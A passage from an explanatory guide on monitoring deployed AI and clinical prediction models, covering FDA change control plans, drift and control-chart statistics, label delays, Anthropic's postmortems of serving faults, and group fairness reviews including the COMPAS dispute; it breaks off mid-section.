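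The December 2024 version gives the most detail on how a plan works. FDA advises companies to propose a small number of specific changes, all within the device's intended use. For each change, the company states where new data will come from, how it will retrain the model, which results the new version must achieve and how users will learn of the update. The company tests the new version on data its developers had no access to, and compares it with both the original device and the latest version. If the new version fails, the company records the failure and does not release it. It may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan.

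The maker of the intensive-care software planned to reduce false alarms, and it can release a retrained version that does so within the sensitivity margin directly to hospitals. If the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker cannot advertise this without a new authorisation, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions about the future. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out a planned change but has to use a different reference standard, meaning a different way of establishing the true answer. It would also need a new submission. FDA may seize a product if its maker departs from the plan.

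Under this approach, much of the judgement happens at the start. FDA doesn't intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate, so the company checks its own updates against criteria the agency accepted earlier. A vague criterion therefore does more damage than in an ordinary approval. Reusing one test set is another risk, since developers gradually learn which versions score well on it. FDA asks companies how they will prevent this but doesn't prescribe a method.

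*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, an international forum of medical device regulators, also calls for acceptance criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". It recommends version numbers for the plan itself, so that nobody confuses the authorised plan with a later draft. The document is not binding, and some countries may not accept such plans at all. In the US, the wider guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft from January 2025, which FDA aims to finalise in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

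A hospital can use the same method for its own approvals. The "changes allowed" entry in its profile is a one-line version of such a plan. Recalibration is a sensible change to allow, but only with the attached condition, because it can lower sensitivity, as it did in the veterans' readmission model.

### Profiles for language models

Suppose the hospital also rents a language model to draft discharge letters to family doctors. The profile for this system has to deal with several difficulties. The system has no single decision threshold, and it can write different letters from the same notes. Whether a letter is good enough is partly a matter of opinion, and the provider may replace the model without telling anyone.

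The record starts with a fixed set of tasks, for example the notes of 200 past patients, with enough patients from each group to compare the groups. The hospital should keep the set private so nobody can tune a model to it. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in the score cannot come from a change in the patients. But a fixed set will miss new kinds of cases, so the hospital also needs to grade a sample of recent letters.

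Repeated runs show how much the answers vary. Say the model always writes a correct letter for 180 of the 200 patients and does so half the time for the other 20. Its average score is:

(180 + 20 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.95

If the hospital runs the set once this month and once next month, the two scores can easily differ by 0.03 with the same model. Averaging five runs each time reduces this to about 0.014, so the hospital can set a tighter tolerance. However, the five runs cover the same 200 patients, so they don't show how the model performs on kinds of patient missing from the set. The profile should also record how many tasks the model gets right every time, which here is about 181, or 90%. A doctor who sees only one letter learns more from this figure than from the average.

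The grading rules need to be specific enough for two people to reach the same verdict. For example, a rule that fails any letter that omits, adds or alters a medicine, a dose or a follow-up appointment is better than one that only says the letter must be accurate. At three minutes a letter, grading 1,000 letters takes 50 hours, so the hospital may want to use another language model. If it does, the profile must include the grading model's version and instructions, and how often it agreed with human graders. Otherwise, an update to the grading model could be mistaken for a change in the letters.

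The last addition is a log showing which model version produced each letter. A provider can serve successive models under one name, so the hospital should request a fixed version where one is available and store the version identifier, date, instructions and settings with every answer. If the provider supplies no identifier, staff can run a few of the fixed tasks every day and look for sudden changes in the results, though this can miss small changes.

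Regulators have not settled what such a profile must contain. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Katten, the paper suggests that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the device maker's own. Device makers who rent a model would struggle to do this without the provider's help. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the discussion paper contains 26 questions for the public and is neither draft nor final guidance.

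### Common failures

The most basic failure is a profile with no figures by group. The hospital's overall sensitivity of 0.80 could have combined 0.82 in group A (140 of 170 cases) with 0.67 in group B (20 of 30). A reviewer who found 0.67 in group B two years later could not tell from the profile whether the model had declined for that group or had always missed a third of its cases. Staff can sometimes reconstruct the launch figures from old records, but only if they kept both the scores and the group data.

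A baseline taken from the vendor's data can also mislead. If the vendor measured a sensitivity of 0.86 at its own test hospitals and the model achieves 0.80 at the hospital using it, the first reading will look like a sharp decline. A vendor figure that is too low is worse. If the vendor reports 0.74, local sensitivity can fall from 0.80 to 0.75 and still look like an improvement. FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. This makes the vendor's figure more trustworthy, but the vendor's patients may still differ from the hospital's. The vendor's figures can help a hospital decide whether to try a model, but the baseline should come from the trial run.

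The third failure is harder to notice because every step follows the rules. Suppose the hospital compares each update with the previous version, using the tolerance of 0.03, and then adopts the new result as its baseline. If each of five updates loses 0.02, all five pass, but the total loss is 0.10.

| Version | Sensitivity | Loss since previous version | Loss since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.80 | – | – |
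| Update 1 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Update 2 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Update 3 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Update 4 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Update 5 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

All five updates pass, yet the model now misses 60 returning patients a month instead of 40 and is no better than the nurses were without it. If the hospital had compared each update with the model's performance at launch, it would have stopped at the second update. The floor would have stopped it at the third, as long as nobody had lowered the floor along with the baseline.

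This is why FDA's comparison with both the original and the latest version is useful. To make it, the hospital must keep the launch version working and run it on the same recent patients as the update. That comparison shows whether the updates have made the model worse. Comparing current performance with the recorded launch value of 0.80 shows whether performance has fallen for any reason, including a change in the patients.

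The two comparisons can give different results. If changes in the patients have lowered sensitivity to 0.72 and an update raises it to 0.74, rejecting the update would leave patients with the worse model. The hospital should install the update and still treat the system as below its floor.

Sometimes a new baseline is justified, for example after a merger brings in a different population. FDA's rules for one common type of authorisation allow for this. A company that submits a new device for comparison with one already on the market must use the version authorised before any changes under the plan. It can use an updated version only after FDA has cleared that version in a later submission. A hospital can likewise require a new approval before changing its baseline, keep the old launch figures in the profile, and require a separate written reason for any change to the floor.

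## Detecting a change in performance between audits

A hospital that audits its readmission model once a year could run a failing model for months before anyone noticed. To find out sooner, it has to use the data it collects every day. It can check patients' ages, diagnoses and risk scores as soon as they are discharged. But to know whether the model still flags the right patients, it has to wait 30 days to see whether they were readmitted.

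### Checks that need no labels

The simplest check is the alert rate, the share of patients whom the model flags. At launch, the hospital's model flagged 160 patients a month who returned and 540 who did not, or 35% of the 2,000 discharged. By chance alone, the monthly rate would vary between about 33% and 37%. If a laboratory began reporting blood results in different units and the rate jumped to 50%, staff would know within days that something was wrong. A loss of sensitivity is much harder to detect this way. If the model missed 20 more returning patients a month, sensitivity would fall from 0.80 to 0.70, but the alert rate would fall only from 35% to 34%.

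A more detailed check compares today's patients with those at launch. Banks have long done this with credit-scoring models, because a bank may wait a year to learn which borrowers default. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define as:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

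Here qⱼ is the share of people in category j at launch and Pⱼ is the share now. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one.

Suppose that at launch 30% of the hospital's patients were under 50, 40% were aged 50 to 69 and 30% were 70 or older. Now the shares are 25%, 35% and 40%:

(−0.05) × ln(0.25 / 0.30) + (−0.05) × ln(0.35 / 0.40) + 0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.30) = 0.045

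The customary rule counts this as no substantial change, although the share of the oldest patients has grown by a third. Chance can't explain the change. With 2,000 patients and three categories, the index would exceed about 0.003 by chance only 5% of the time.

The usual cut-offs are the same regardless of the number of people or categories. With only 50 patients in ten equal categories, the index would average about 0.2 even if nothing had changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to find a suitable cut-off by simulation. A computer draws as many simulated patients as there are in the current sample, using each category's share at launch, and calculates the index. After thousands of repetitions, the cut-off is set at the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

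False alarms can be very frequent without such an adjustment. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on a standard dataset in which nothing changed. With a cut-off of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, 29 days with batches of 100, about 12 days with 150 and fewer than two with 200. These numbers come from a single dataset, but a small clinic that runs daily checks on its patient data should expect similar problems.

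With very large samples, by contrast, a test can detect real changes that are too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a probability of 0.15% that chance would produce such a difference. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest also reporting how far the two distributions overlap, which is easier to explain to managers. For the hospital's age groups, the overlap is 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.90, so 90% of the distribution is unchanged.

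### Why inputs and performance can change separately

A model's inputs can change without its performance falling. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a model that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions, using 239,235 X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived, from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. A detector that compared the images and the model's outputs over time registered the start and end of the first wave, with some delay, but the model's average AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases above non-cases, hardly changed.

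A hospital that had switched off the model at the first alarm might have lost a useful tool. But the stable AUC was an average over all 14 conditions. When Kore and colleagues simulated other changes in the patients, scores for individual conditions changed more than the averages did, so a stable average does not rule out a decline for one disease.

The detector also needed a lot of data. With samples of 500 images, it never detected a simulated increase in the proportion of men. With 4,000 images, it did so once the increase reached 40%. A large hospital might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

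Performance can also fall while the inputs look normal. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates this by changing the link between one input and the outcome in artificial data. The model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, fell substantially, but the usual monitors gave no reliable alarm. The few alerts they raised also appeared before any change. A simulation built to defeat these monitors can't show how often they fail in practice, but the monitors would also miss the effect of a new home-care service on old people's risk of readmission.

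An input alarm also doesn't identify what caused the shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a different mix of customers and a faulty database join can produce the same shift. A new mix may require retraining, but a faulty join needs repair, and retraining on its output would build the fault into the model. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everybody's credit for marketing purposes. Each check adds an enquiry to a person's record, so a model that treats enquiries as a warning sign will rate everyone as riskier.

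Kore and colleagues suggest using input alarms to decide when to pay for new labels. This seems sensible where labels are expensive, as long as the organisation also labels some cases on a fixed schedule. Otherwise it would not check for declines in performance that happen without a change in the inputs.

### Testing performance against the tolerance and the floor

Once labels arrive, the hospital can compare its sensitivity with the limits in the approved profile. Dolin and colleagues set this out as two statistical tests. Each starts from a default assumption, H₀, and rejects it in favour of the alternative, H₁, only when the evidence is strong. For the tolerance τ, with M₀ as performance at launch and M₁ as performance now:

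H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

For the floor:

H₀: M₁ ≥ floor

H₁: M₁ < floor

A test can raise a false alarm (a Type I error), indicating a breach when performance is within the limit, or it can miss a real breach (a Type II error). The hospital chooses the false alarm rate it will accept, commonly 5%, and the number of cases then determines how often the test misses a breach.

In a quarter with 600 returning patients, the floor test reports a breach when measured sensitivity falls to:

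0.75 − 1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 600) = 0.721

That means the model flagged 432 or fewer of the 600. If its true sensitivity had fallen to 0.70, the test would detect this in about 87% of quarters. Group B has only 90 returning patients a quarter, so the model would have to flag 60 or fewer of them for the test to signal a decline, and the test would detect the same fall in about 28% of quarters. The tolerance test must also account for uncertainty in the launch figure, so measured sensitivity has to fall to about 0.735 before the hospital can be confident that the true drop exceeds 0.03.

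A reading of 0.74 is therefore below the floor, but not by a statistically significant amount. Dolin and colleagues describe the tolerance test as useful for demonstrating that performance has held up, but their version assumes that performance is acceptable unless there is enough evidence against it, and a small sample will rarely provide that evidence. To demonstrate that the model is still good enough, the hospital would have to reverse the hypotheses and assume a breach, and it would then need a reading of at least 0.78 in that quarter. For a system that can harm people, it makes sense to investigate any reading below a limit and use the formal test to judge how strong the evidence of a decline is.

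Both tests can miss a decline in one group if an improvement in another offsets it. Suppose the model flags three more of group A's monthly cases and three fewer of group B's. Overall sensitivity is still 160 / 200 = 0.80, but in group B it has fallen from 24 / 30 (0.80) to 21 / 30 (0.70). Dolin and colleagues propose a further test, which marks each prediction as correct or incorrect and checks whether the combined pattern of patient characteristics and correctness has changed. This could find declines in groups that nobody had thought to list. But the test also responds when only the mix of patients changes, so after an alarm staff still have to work out whether the model has become worse for anyone.

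### Repeated checks and false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If the hospital tests every month on new patients, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

Testing several groups and several measures makes a false alarm more likely. Recalculating a result each day as data accumulate, and stopping as soon as it becomes significant, has the same effect, because random variation could produce a significant result at each recalculation.

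The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 12 monthly tests of the floor, each may give a false alarm only 0.4% of the time. The correction also makes real declines harder to detect. If true sensitivity fell to 0.70, a single month's test would detect the decline 47% of the time without the correction and 16% with it. Singh also reports that the correction reduces false alarms but makes detection less likely, although the study's detailed counts of false alarms are the same with and without it.

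Control charts, which factories developed to monitor production, are better suited to repeated checks. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from its usual value. The hospital expects 40 misses a month, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so 57 or more would trigger an alarm. If the miss rate rose from 0.20 to 0.30, about 70% of months would trigger one. If it rose only to 0.25, about 14% would, because the chart tests each month separately and doesn't combine the evidence from several slightly bad months in a row.

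Other charts combine evidence over time. An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, updates a running average E with each new reading x:

Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.2, the latest month has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. This weighting works well for gradual changes. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up differences from the expected rate and is designed to detect small changes that persist.

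### A cumulative-sum chart for the hospital

The hospital first decides what decline it wants to detect. Here it is a rise in the miss rate from 0.20 to 0.30, which would take sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70. The chart then gives each returning patient a score based on how much better one miss rate explains the result than the other. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, and a hit is 0.875 times as likely:

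Miss: ln(0.30 / 0.20) = +0.405

Hit: ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.134

Staff add these scores to a running total as each label arrives. Whenever the total would fall below zero, they reset it to zero.

| Returning patient | Did the model flag the patient? | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −0.134 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | No | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Yes | −0.134 | 0.271 |
| 4 | No | +0.405 | 0.676 |
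| 5 | Yes | −0.134 | 0.542 |
| 6 | Yes | −0.134 | 0.408 |

The alarm sounds when the total reaches 4. Ten misses in a row would be enough, but usually the total climbs slowly through a mixture of hits and misses. At a miss rate of 0.20, the average change per case is negative, so the total keeps returning to zero:

0.20 × 0.405 − 0.80 × 0.134 = −0.026

At a miss rate of 0.30 it is positive:

0.30 × 0.405 − 0.70 × 0.134 = +0.028

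Dividing 4 by 0.028 gives a detection time of roughly 140 cases. With 200 returning patients a month, that is about three weeks. Group B has 30 a month, so the same decline would take nearly five months to detect.

The resets keep a long good period from delaying the alarm. Without them, the total would be around −62 after a year at the launch miss rate. If the model then got worse, the total would take more than 2,000 further cases to return to zero.

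The hospital sets the alarm level by simulation. A computer generates a long series of imaginary patients with a miss rate of 0.20, runs the chart and records how many cases pass before a false alarm. It repeats this thousands of times for each possible level. Then it does the same with a miss rate of 0.30 to find the average delay before a true alarm. The results should be close to these approximate figures:

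| Alarm level | Cases before a false alarm, on average | Cases to detect the decline, on average | Detection time in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 80 | Under 3 months |
| 4 | 2,400 | 115 | About 4 months |
| 5 | 6,900 | 150 | 5 months |

The average of 115 cases at level 4 is lower than the figure calculated by hand because the resets stop early hits from pulling the total below zero. Individual runs vary a lot, so 140 is a reasonable figure for planning.

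At level 4, the chart for all patients would give a false alarm about once a year. Group B takes more than six years to accumulate 2,400 cases, which suggests that the level is needlessly high there. With a level of 3, group B's chart would give a false alarm about every 27 months and detect the decline more than a month sooner. The hospital can choose a level for each group by simulating that group's chart separately.

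A chart designed to detect a particular decline is slower to detect a smaller one. If sensitivity fell only to the floor of 0.75, the chart would rise only slightly per case on average, and an alarm would take around 300 cases. Those cases would take six or seven weeks to accumulate across all patients, but ten months in group B.

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used cumulative-sum charts to monitor the sensitivity of a cancer-detection model in simulations, and found that they quickly detected a lasting drop. The simulations also varied which group of patients deviated and by how much. True labels were available at once, so a clinic would have to add its own wait for labels to the detection time.

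### Tests that are valid whenever the hospital stops

Even a well-designed cumulative-sum chart will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some newer tests limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often anyone checks the results. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should have this property and should not raise an alarm over harmless changes.

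Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe how such a test works. It tracks the average error rate since launch and calculates a lower bound, Lₜ, that is very likely to stay below the true average at every point in time. It also calculates an upper bound, U₀, on the error rate at launch. The alarm sounds when:

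Lₜ > U₀ + tolerance

For the hospital, the simplest formula for the upper bound gives:

0.20 + √(ln(1 / 0.025) / (2 × 1,200)) = 0.239

Adding the tolerance of 0.03 gives 0.269. The hospital can limit the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's entire life to 5% by allotting 2.5% to each of the two bounds.

The guarantee requires more cases. If the miss rate had been 0.30 since launch, the hospital would need about 850 cases for an ordinary lower bound to exceed 0.269, and more for a bound that holds at every look. The cumulative-sum chart would take about 115 cases.

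Averaging over the whole period causes a further delay when a model deteriorates late. Suppose the miss rate is 0.20 for two years and then rises to 0.30. Even if the hospital knew the true rates exactly, the average since launch would take more than ten months after the rise to exceed 0.23. For routine monitoring, the cumulative-sum chart seems the better choice. A test with a lifetime guarantee is more useful where a false alarm would be very harmful, for example by automatically switching off a system that patients depend on.

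### Late and missing labels

These calculations leave out the wait for labels. Including it raises the hospital's detection time from three weeks to about seven, and group B's from five months to nearly six. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct declining performance, concludes that because of this delay, methods based on labels suit scheduled audits better than real-time monitoring.

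Using labels as soon as they arrive can be misleading. Suppose a third of returning patients come back within a week, and the model flags 90% of them but only 75% of those who return later. Its overall sensitivity is 80%. If the hospital looks at last week's discharges, it will see only the early returns and calculate 90%. The model will always seem to perform best on the most recent patients, which can hide a real decline for several weeks.

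The safe remedy is to count patients only after their 30 days are complete and accept the delay. Alternatively, the hospital can chart seven-day readmissions separately and compare them with the seven-day figure from launch. This gives an earlier warning, but it uses only a third of the cases and won't detect a decline among patients who return later. Dolin and colleagues describe several such surrogate labels, including billing codes and laboratory results, and warn that they can be noisy or become less reliable over time, so the hospital would need to keep checking the surrogate against the true outcome.

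Some labels are available only if someone pays to collect them. A benefits agency can investigate a random sample of the applications its model did not flag, but if 3% are faulty, 1,000 investigations will find only about 30 cases and will burden about 970 people who did nothing wrong. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the cases whose labels would be most informative, such as those where the model is least certain. This requires fewer labels, but the chosen cases are harder than the usual caseload, so an estimate of the model's sensitivity based on them will be too low unless it corrects for how they were selected.

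Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of true labels needed by adding estimated ones. Suppose a second language model grades 1,000 of the hospital's discharge letters and fails 8% of them. A doctor also grades a random sample of 100 other letters and fails 12%, whereas the grading model fails 9% of the same 100. The difference corrects the larger sample:

0.08 + (0.12 − 0.09) = 0.11

The correction removes the grading model's bias on average, even if the model is poor. But a grading model that often disagrees with the doctor saves little work, because the correction is then imprecise. The doctor must also keep grading randomly chosen new letters for as long as monitoring continues.

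Auditors can also look for a change in performance without new labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method that uses only the inputs to detect a rise in a model's errors, and reports that it detects them well while controlling false alarms. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are difficult to check. This is a serious weakness because the calibration may also have changed.

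### Labels that the system has altered

The hospital's calls create a different problem, since they change the outcomes that the hospital measures. If s is the share of patients heading for readmission whom the model flags, and e is the share of those flagged readmissions that the calls prevent, measured sensitivity is:

s(1 − e) / (s(1 − e) + 1 − s)

This is why calls that prevent a quarter of flagged readmissions cut measured sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.75 with no change in the model. Measuring the baseline with the calls in place avoids the problem only while the calls stay equally effective. Suppose they prevented a quarter of flagged readmissions at launch, when 160 flagged patients and 40 unflagged patients returned each month. Without any calls, about 213 flagged patients would have returned. If the nurses improve and prevent 40% of those readmissions, 128 flagged patients will return,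 and measured sensitivity will be:

128 / (128 + 40) = 0.76

This breaches the tolerance because the programme is working better. If the nurses stopped calling, measured sensitivity would rise to 213 / 253 = 0.84, and the chart would show an improvement even though more patients returned to hospital.

Retraining on these outcomes can make matters worse. When extra care prevents a readmission, the model learns that the patient's risk was low, a feedback loop that Dolin and colleagues list among the causes of drift. The next version may then stop flagging the patients whom the calls help most.

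The most direct remedy is to withhold calls from a small random sample of flagged patients and see how many are readmitted. A 5% sample would be 35 patients a month. About 11 of them would be readmitted, compared with eight if nurses had called, so the hospital would be accepting nearly three extra readmissions a month to get accurate labels. An ethics committee might reasonably refuse, especially if the calls are known to work.

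An easier check uses only the patients whom the model did not flag, because the calls never affected them. At launch, 40 of these 1,300 patients returned each month, or 3.1%. If sensitivity fell to 0.70, about 60 of 1,320 would return, or 4.5%. The rate could also rise because patients had become sicker, so staff would have to check whether patients' health at discharge had changed. The hospital can instead correct its readings using an earlier estimate of how many readmissions the calls prevent. This takes almost no extra work, but the correction will be wrong as soon as the calls become more or less effective. Whichever remedy it chooses, the hospital should record who received a call and when, since nobody can reconstruct this reliably later.

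### Faults that degraded Claude's answers

A company that serves a language model has far more data than a hospital, but it can still be slow to notice a decline. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described faults in the software and servers that run its model Claude. These faults had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began misdirecting 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. Some had this happen repeatedly, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server.

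The other two faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. The other involved a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. This fault could make the system drop the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers had removed a workaround that was hiding it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

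Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed most of the fixes between 2 and 16 September. The company gives several reasons for the delay:

- Its tests did not capture the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
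- The tests were noisy, and the company admits that it relied on them too heavily.
- The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.
- When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change.

An average score would have been of little use in the first weeks. Suppose misdirection turned a right answer into a wrong one for half of the affected requests. With 0.8% of requests affected, the success rate would fall by 0.4 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 tasks with a success rate of 90%, the score varies by about two points either way through chance, so a drop that small would be hard to detect. If all the test requests went to the right servers, the misdirection would not have affected the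 score.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve its customers, but it was slow to detect a new decline. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the decline to three changes in Claude Code and related products. In March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning, and later that month a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning during some sessions. In April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Once again, neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first, and users' reports led to the fixes.

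These are the company's own accounts, and outsiders cannot check how many answers were affected. They still show that recording a model's version is not enough, because answers can get worse while the version stays the same. The hospital should send its fixed test tasks for discharge letters through the same connection as real letters, at varied times of day. It should also give family doctors an easy way to report a bad letter, and store each report with the time and the settings used. Staff can then plot these reports on a separate control chart and compare the date of any rise with the dates of known changes.

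## Reviewing performance by group on a standing schedule

When a control chart triggers an alarm for group B's patients, the members of the fairness review decide how to respond. Rebocho and colleagues found no formal requirement for how often anyone should audit healthcare AI after release, and no agreed guidance on which roles an audit team needs, so a hospital has to write its own rules for these reviews.

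### How the hospital runs its review

The medical director chairs the hospital's review group. The deputy medical director, who owns the model, attends and answers questions but does not chair, because someone responsible for a system has a reason to find it sound. The other members are the nurse who runs the phone calls, a ward doctor, an analyst, the data protection officer and two patient representatives, one of them from group B. If a company supplied the model, its staff can explain the figures but leave before the review group decides.

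The group meets every quarter. Patients discharged at the end of March can return until the end of April, so the figures for January to March are complete in early May. Members receive them a week before a mid-May meeting. A model that began failing on 1 January could therefore run for four and a half months before the group discussed it. For this reason, the control charts keep running between meetings, and the chair can call an extra meeting.

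The main page for one such meeting might look like this:

| Group | Returning patients | Flagged | Sensitivity (95% range) | Launch value | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 600 | 477 | 0.80 (0.76 to 0.83) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Group A | 510 | 413 | 0.81 (0.78 to 0.84) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Group B | 90 | 64 | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Further pages show specificity and calibration for each group, the number of patients whose group is unknown, complaints, changes to the model or its inputs, and any unfinished actions from the last meeting.

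The reviewers choose the patient groups, measures and statistical tests before they see any results. An analyst who can try four measures on a dozen groups will usually find one result that makes the model look fair and another that makes it look unfair. Reviewers may still explore the data, but they treat anything they find as a hypothesis to test on the next quarter's patients.

The review group can accept the results, order an investigation, order a change or pause the model. Some of these responses should be automatic. Group B's sensitivity of 0.71 is below the floor, so an investigation follows, and the members decide only how urgent it is. They ask the ward doctor and the analyst to read the records of the 26 missed patients and report within two weeks. The minutes contain the figures as members saw them, the decision, the reasons, any dissent, and a name and date for each action. They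 also include decisions to do nothing, because an auditor will later want to know whether the group saw a warning and why it did not act.

### Choosing the measure: the COMPAS dispute

Two people can look at the same results and disagree about whether a system is fair, because they care about different errors. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the scores of people charged in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, treating every score above "low" as a higher-risk rating:

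| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| Rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those who reoffended | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher-risk | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row, where a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing regardless of the defendant's race. Other critics showed that the scores were well calibrated in both groups. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that a tool that serves judges well can look very different to defendants, especially those it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

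Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the figures could not all have been equal. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates higher-risk. Then:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

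Suppose the tool had a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.37 in both groups. With reoffending rates of 51.4% and 39.4%, the false alarm rates would have to be:

Black defendants: (0.514 / 0.486) × (0.39 / 0.61) × 0.63 = 0.43

White defendants: (0.394 / 0.606) × (0.39 / 0.61) × 0.63 = 0.26

Nobody could have removed this gap by adjusting the tool while keeping the other two figures equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for non-cases in both groups. A little algebra shows the conflict. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its outcome rate, p. With y as the average score of true cases and x as that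 of non-cases:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives:

(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

A risk score can meet three fairness conditions across two groups only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal outcome rates. The score must be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30 percent of the people scored 0.3 have the outcome. People who have the outcome must also get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the outcome rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as much as to software.

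So the review has to decide which errors matter most, and that depends on what happens to the people the system flags. Chouldechova works out the consequence for a simple sentencing rule. If a higher-risk rating added 12 months to every sentence, then among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants in Broward County would serve longer on average by:

(0.448 − 0.235) × 12 = 2.6 months

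False alarms are the main harm there. In the hospital, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call, whereas a missed patient gets no help, so the hospital makes sensitivity its main measure. It still needs to monitor calibration by group. As Kleinberg and colleagues explain, if the same score means a higher risk in one group than in another, people using the scores have a reason to treat the two groups differently.

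The proofs mean that no model will ever pass a review that requires equality on every measure, but they don't justify every gap. Better information about group B's patients could reduce the model's errors in that group without harming anyone, and the floor applies whatever the cause of a low reading. Vadlamani and colleagues draw the lesson from COMPAS that auditors who haven't specified their criteria can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

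*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff incorrectly, which left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting the error lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changed the predictive values, but the false alarm and miss rates hardly changed, so the central finding still held. A hospital would make the same mistake if it counted returning patients over a longer period than patients who stayed well.

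### How many cases a group needs

Having chosen sensitivity, the hospital needs to know how many of group B's returning patients it must observe before it can detect a decline. Suppose the true value falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. These two choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842 on the normal curve:

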